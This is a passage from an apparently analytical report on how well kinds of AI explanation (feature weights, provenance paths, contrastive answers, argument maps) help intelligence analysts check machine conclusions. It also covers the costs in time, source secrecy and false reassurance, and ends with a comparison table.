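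The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers, which resembles a contrastive explanation. In the pilot study, this reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers but helped less when the AI was right. An adaptive version, which explained the second answer only when the AI was unsure, made people more sceptical at the right times but did not make them more accurate overall. People preferred explanations written by humans to the AI's own, but did not make significantly better decisions with them.

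#### Explanations that make checking cheap

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to check, and that most explanations fail because they don't. A path drawn through a maze, for example, lets someone check the solution quickly without having to solve the maze. Highlighting the words that made a program classify a film review as positive doesn't help in the same way, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

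Of 29 results compiled from earlier studies, five involved explanations that let people check the AI's answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The explanations in the other 24 did not allow this. In 21 of these, the combination did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the remaining three it did better, but it did just as well without the explanation.

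The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed checking, when the results were already public. Someone who did not know the results might have classified a few explanations differently. The review also stops in 2023, and none of its 29 results comes from intelligence analysis.

The theory fits the Tolin chain well, because a path with provenance makes checking easy and feature weights do not. In one of the successful cases, though, the highlighted text that helped people answer factual questions came from a source they could trust, such as an encyclopaedia. An analyst who opens the transcript can confirm that the man mentioned the 14th Brigade, but not that he was right.

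Newer research has not shown which explanations help analysts find a weak link. Nasir and colleagues say they have not tested whether their audits help people, and their earlier ratings measured only which explanations users preferred. The READIT experiment was too small to settle whether access to the original documents helps. A better test would give analysts the same chain with different explanations and count how many find the weak link. If 40 per cent found it with feature weights and 70 per cent with a provenance path, researchers would need about 42 analysts per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

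### Time, secrets and false reassurance

Explanations take time to make and to read. One analyst who evaluated CISpaces thought writing out every box would increase the work "tenfold, and time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Several analysts thought the tool was better suited to long-term strategic questions or to training. Toniolo and colleagues reply that the tool's drawbacks come from its interface and its poor fit with other systems, not from the underlying methods. This is only partly convincing, because somebody has to turn the reports into arguments before the method can work. They suggest software could eventually do this, but it could make the same extraction errors as any other tool.

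Checking every link takes a long time, even with a good provenance display. If an analyst receives 30 summaries a day, each with four links that take five minutes apiece to check, checking them all takes ten hours. Checking only the weakest link in each summary takes two and a half hours. Designers can therefore save analysts a lot of time by sorting links by the quality of their support, provided the sorting is right.

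Provenance can also expose secret sources. If the display gives the time and place of an intercepted call, a leak could show the adversary which phone is compromised. The CISpaces analysts raised security restrictions as an obstacle to sharing their maps. The display could instead show most readers only "one intercepted call, speaker unidentified" and let cleared reviewers open the rest. Giving each source a code would also let readers see when two links rely on the same source. But if every report from source A stops in the week that the adversary arrests a clerk, anyone who holds the reports can guess who the source was. An uncleared user who can run removal tests might also discover that a conclusion depends on something they are not allowed to see.

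The greatest danger may be that an explanation reassures people without informing them. Some of the workers who judged beer and book reviews said they used the highlights to read faster. This saves time when the highlights are good, but readers may miss an important sentence when they are poor. Critical questions can also give false reassurance if a language model fills in a plausible answer to each one and the analyst sees a map full of green ticks.

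Designers have proposed tools that present the evidence for and against several answers and leave the choice to the user. Fok and Weld think this may reduce the tendency to settle on the machine's first suggestion, but warn that making people think harder takes time and effort. They also point out that an inaccurate tool can still be useful, at least when checking its answers takes almost no time or effort. Suppose a person classifies 50 per cent of images correctly and the AI only 10 per cent, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. With the AI's help, the person classifies 55 per cent correctly.

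### The explanations compared with what analysts ask for

The ratings below follow from how each kind of explanation works and assume a competent design. They are not experimental results.

| Explanation | Exposes the 0.6 link? | Opens the source? | Shows what is missing? | Shows how sure, and why? | Helps to correct a link? | Repeatable later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Shows only that the call matters | No | No | Influence, not quality | Hardly | Yes, with the same model and data |
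| Path with provenance | Yes, with the reason | Yes | Unknown dates and sources, but not unstated assumptions | Yes, for each link | Yes | Yes, if the agency keeps old versions |
| Contrastive answer | Yes, with a good alternative | Only with citations | Some rival explanations | Shows which evidence decides | Partly | Yes, with the same question and data |
| Argument map with critical questions | Yes, if the analyst asks the right question | Yes, with provenance attached | Unanswered questions | Reasons, but no degrees | Yes | Yes |
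| Removing a link | Only alongside the support for each link | No | No | Shows dependence, not doubt | Shows what a correction would change | Yes, though language models need many runs |
| A language model's own account | Sometimes | Only with citations | Unreliably | Unreliably | Not in the graph itself | Poorly, unless the agency saves the reply |
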